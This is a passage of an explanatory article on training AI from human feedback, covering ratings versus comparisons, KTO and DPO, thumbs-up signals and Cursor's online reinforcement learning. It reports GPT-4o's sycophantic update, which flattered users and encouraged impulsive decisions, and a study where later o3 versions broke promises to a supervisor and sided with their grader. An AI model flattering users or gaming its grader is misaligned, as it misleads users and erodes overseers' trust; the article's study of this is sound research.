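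Christiano and colleagues largely avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, which in effect made each Atari game a continuing task. Knox and Stone had proposed the same remedy for positive circuits, but Christiano and colleagues used it because the end of an episode can give away information about the task.

Raters using this method don't teach live, so they can't lure a robot towards a target, as the TurtleBot's trainer did, or see at once whether an answer had any effect. They also can't say directly how strongly they approve. The reward model can estimate this only from how consistently people choose. If they prefer one kind of clip 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies a gap of 1 between the totals, and if they prefer it 95 per cent of the time, a gap of about 3.

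### Ratings or comparisons?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also tested which of the two a network learns from more easily, using answers from a program that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better than scores in the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varied widely, but neither was consistently better in Atari. Because the program's scores were perfect, the experiment didn't measure how consistently people give scores.

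A rating can carry more information than a comparison and requires less watching. Someone who rates 100 clips on a five-point scale gives up to 232 bits, while 100 comparisons give about 100 bits and require the person to watch 200 clips. If the ratings are spread evenly over the scale, they also put 4,000 pairs of clips in order, but some of those pairs contain clips that the person rated an hour apart, perhaps by different standards.

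In January 2026, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor made this case in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* and introduced R4. This method takes one clip from each rating class, predicts the return of each, and compares the order of the predictions with the order of the ratings. Suppose a person rated three clips 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good), and the model predicts returns of 5, 3 and 8. The predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is their mean, 0.67. R4 uses smoothed ranks because ordinary ranks change in jumps and have no useful slope for training.

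Tests with simulated ratings on six robot tasks compared R4 with another rating method and three comparison methods. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three tasks and reached a higher final return in four tasks. The tests counted one rating as equal to one comparison, although a comparison requires twice as much watching. But the simulated ratings matched the true reward without error, so the tests did not address the main objection to ratings, which is that people make errors when giving them.

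Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two robot tasks. Participants chose their own scales of four to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed returns. R4 still learned faster and reached higher returns than the other rating method. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. No one made comparisons, so the study doesn't show which kind of feedback is better for training an agent. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found that rating took less effort than comparing.

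R4 collects absolute scores, but its loss depends only on their order. The network learns that "good" beats "neutral", but not by how much or whether the best clip was any good. Pref-GUIDE similarly converted live scores into comparisons. Collecting scores but training on rankings seems a sensible compromise when one person can rate everything in a short session. Direct comparisons are safer when the work is spread over many raters or several weeks.

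### From pairs of answers to a single thumb

Comparisons suit language models because a person can easily read two answers to the same question and choose one. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers fit a reward model to these choices with the formula above. They then train the language model to maximise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

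However, people who use a chatbot usually see only one answer, which they can give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for training on these single judgements. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

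KTO starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of an answer y to a prompt x:

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. KTO then gives the answer a value v between 0 and 1:

Good answer: v = σ(β(r − z))

Bad answer: v = σ(β(z − r))

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference point z measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy on average, and β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off. Training minimises the average of 1 − v. If good or bad examples are scarce, the designer can give them more weight.

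Suppose an answer has 400 tokens and training has made each about 5 per cent more likely, so r is about 20. If z is 5 and β is 0.1, the answer's value v is 0.82 if a user marked it good, or 0.18 if bad. Training can raise v by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Making everything similar to a good answer more likely helps less, because z rises too.

The resulting update closely resembles COACH's. For one example it is proportional to

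± v(1 − v) ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x)

with a plus sign for a good answer and a minus sign for a bad one. This is a COACH update for a press of +1 or −1, multiplied by v(1 − v). That weight is largest, at 0.25, when r equals z. If training has already made a "good" answer so unlikely that r is 50 below z, the weight is about 38 times smaller. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects the model from mislabelled answers, although it can also make the model ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

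In a test of KTO without the curve, where every label pushes equally hard, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1. COACH is probably less vulnerable because it learns from actions the agent has just taken. KTO trains on a fixed set of answers, so without the curve it would keep lowering the probability of bad answers that the model no longer gives.

### How much does a single judgement lose?

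To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each human preference into one "good" and one "bad" example. This is crude, because the better of two poor answers is labelled "good", but KTO still matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, judged mostly by GPT-4. In one test they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. The KTO model's answers then beat the reference answers 63 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, but KTO clearly worked without the pairs.

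More recent comparisons find little difference between the two methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models on school-level maths problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, KTO scored 51.2 per cent and DPO 49.1. With 7 billion, DPO scored higher, at 83.9 per cent to KTO's 80.2. None of the DPO variants Li tested, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used both methods on the same pool of computer programs, and their scores differed by at most 0.012 on any of seven measures.

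Both studies labelled answers by whether they were correct, not by what people thought of them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did use human preferences in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, for tasks such as summarising posts and answering questions. They found that how a model was adapted to a new subject often mattered more than which of five training methods, including KTO and DPO, was used.

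Researchers are still refining the reference point. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes BCO, a successor to KTO that sets the reference point from the average for good and bad examples in each batch. But a single good-or-bad judgement already seems to be about as useful as a comparison when both come from the same data, and companies can collect far more single judgements.

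### Approval from millions of users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

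OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The case is a warning about relying on user approval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since they were not the only cause.

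OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users tried the model, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and other responses were favourable. A test based on such ratings is unlikely to reveal that the ratings are misleading. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

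Coding tools can learn from users' approval without asking for ratings. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company Cursor trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion and otherwise keep working. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day to collect fresh responses. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports that this cycle takes one and a half to two hours and that the model learns by policy gradient.

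The model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose the reward is +3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one, and 0 for no suggestion. If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 3p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.25. By changing these rewards, the designer can set how confident the model must be before it makes a suggestion.

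According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor has since extended this approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that a company post of 26 March 2026 described training Composer on users' responses to live versions. An open-source system described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The system therefore records a rejection even when the programmer has only stepped away.

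### What more feedback can't fix

A system with many users can gather enough feedback even if each person gives only a few signals, as most of Cobot's users did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 1 per cent of them each rated one answer a week, the company would get five million ratings a week. With that many ratings, careless mistakes largely cancel out, and the ratings cover far more situations than any one trainer could. But pooling them hides differences between people, and OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit everyone.

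More ratings don't help when people approve of the wrong thing. Suppose 80 per cent of users approve of a candid answer and 82 per cent approve of a flattering one. With 100 ratings of each, the two-point difference is much smaller than its standard error of 5.5 points, so a learner could easily miss it. With a million ratings of each, the difference is 36 times its standard error, so the model would learn to flatter.

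TAMER relied on trainers to consider an action's later consequences when they judged it, but a chatbot user who rates an answer straight away may not know whether the advice was good. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Accepting a code suggestion has the same limitation, because the programmer may not discover a bug until the next week.

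### Siding with the grader

A model that has learned what earns approval may keep seeking approval when its developers want something else. This is hard to detect because pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intend usually lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two motives, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

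They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and later choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

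| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users or leadership, but their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The trend was weaker on some tests.

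This is good evidence that the grader's influence grew during this run, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues found further support in a different model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

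The late versions of o3 resemble the agents in Knox and Stone's maze that collected praise and never reached the goal, because in both cases training favoured whatever the feedback rewarded, even where people wanted something else. But o3's grader was an automated program, so the experiment doesn't show what human praise would have done. The maze agents also had no concept of a trainer. Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeking* only for a model that represents its grader and acts on beliefs about it. By that definition, flattery in GPT-4o is not necessarily reward-seeking, since the model could have learned a habit that users liked without having any beliefs about how they would rate it.

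The robot's failure was also easier to notice, since anyone watching the maze could see that the robot never arrived. A model that follows its grader is harder to detect because it behaves just like one that follows its developers until the grader favors something the developers don't want.
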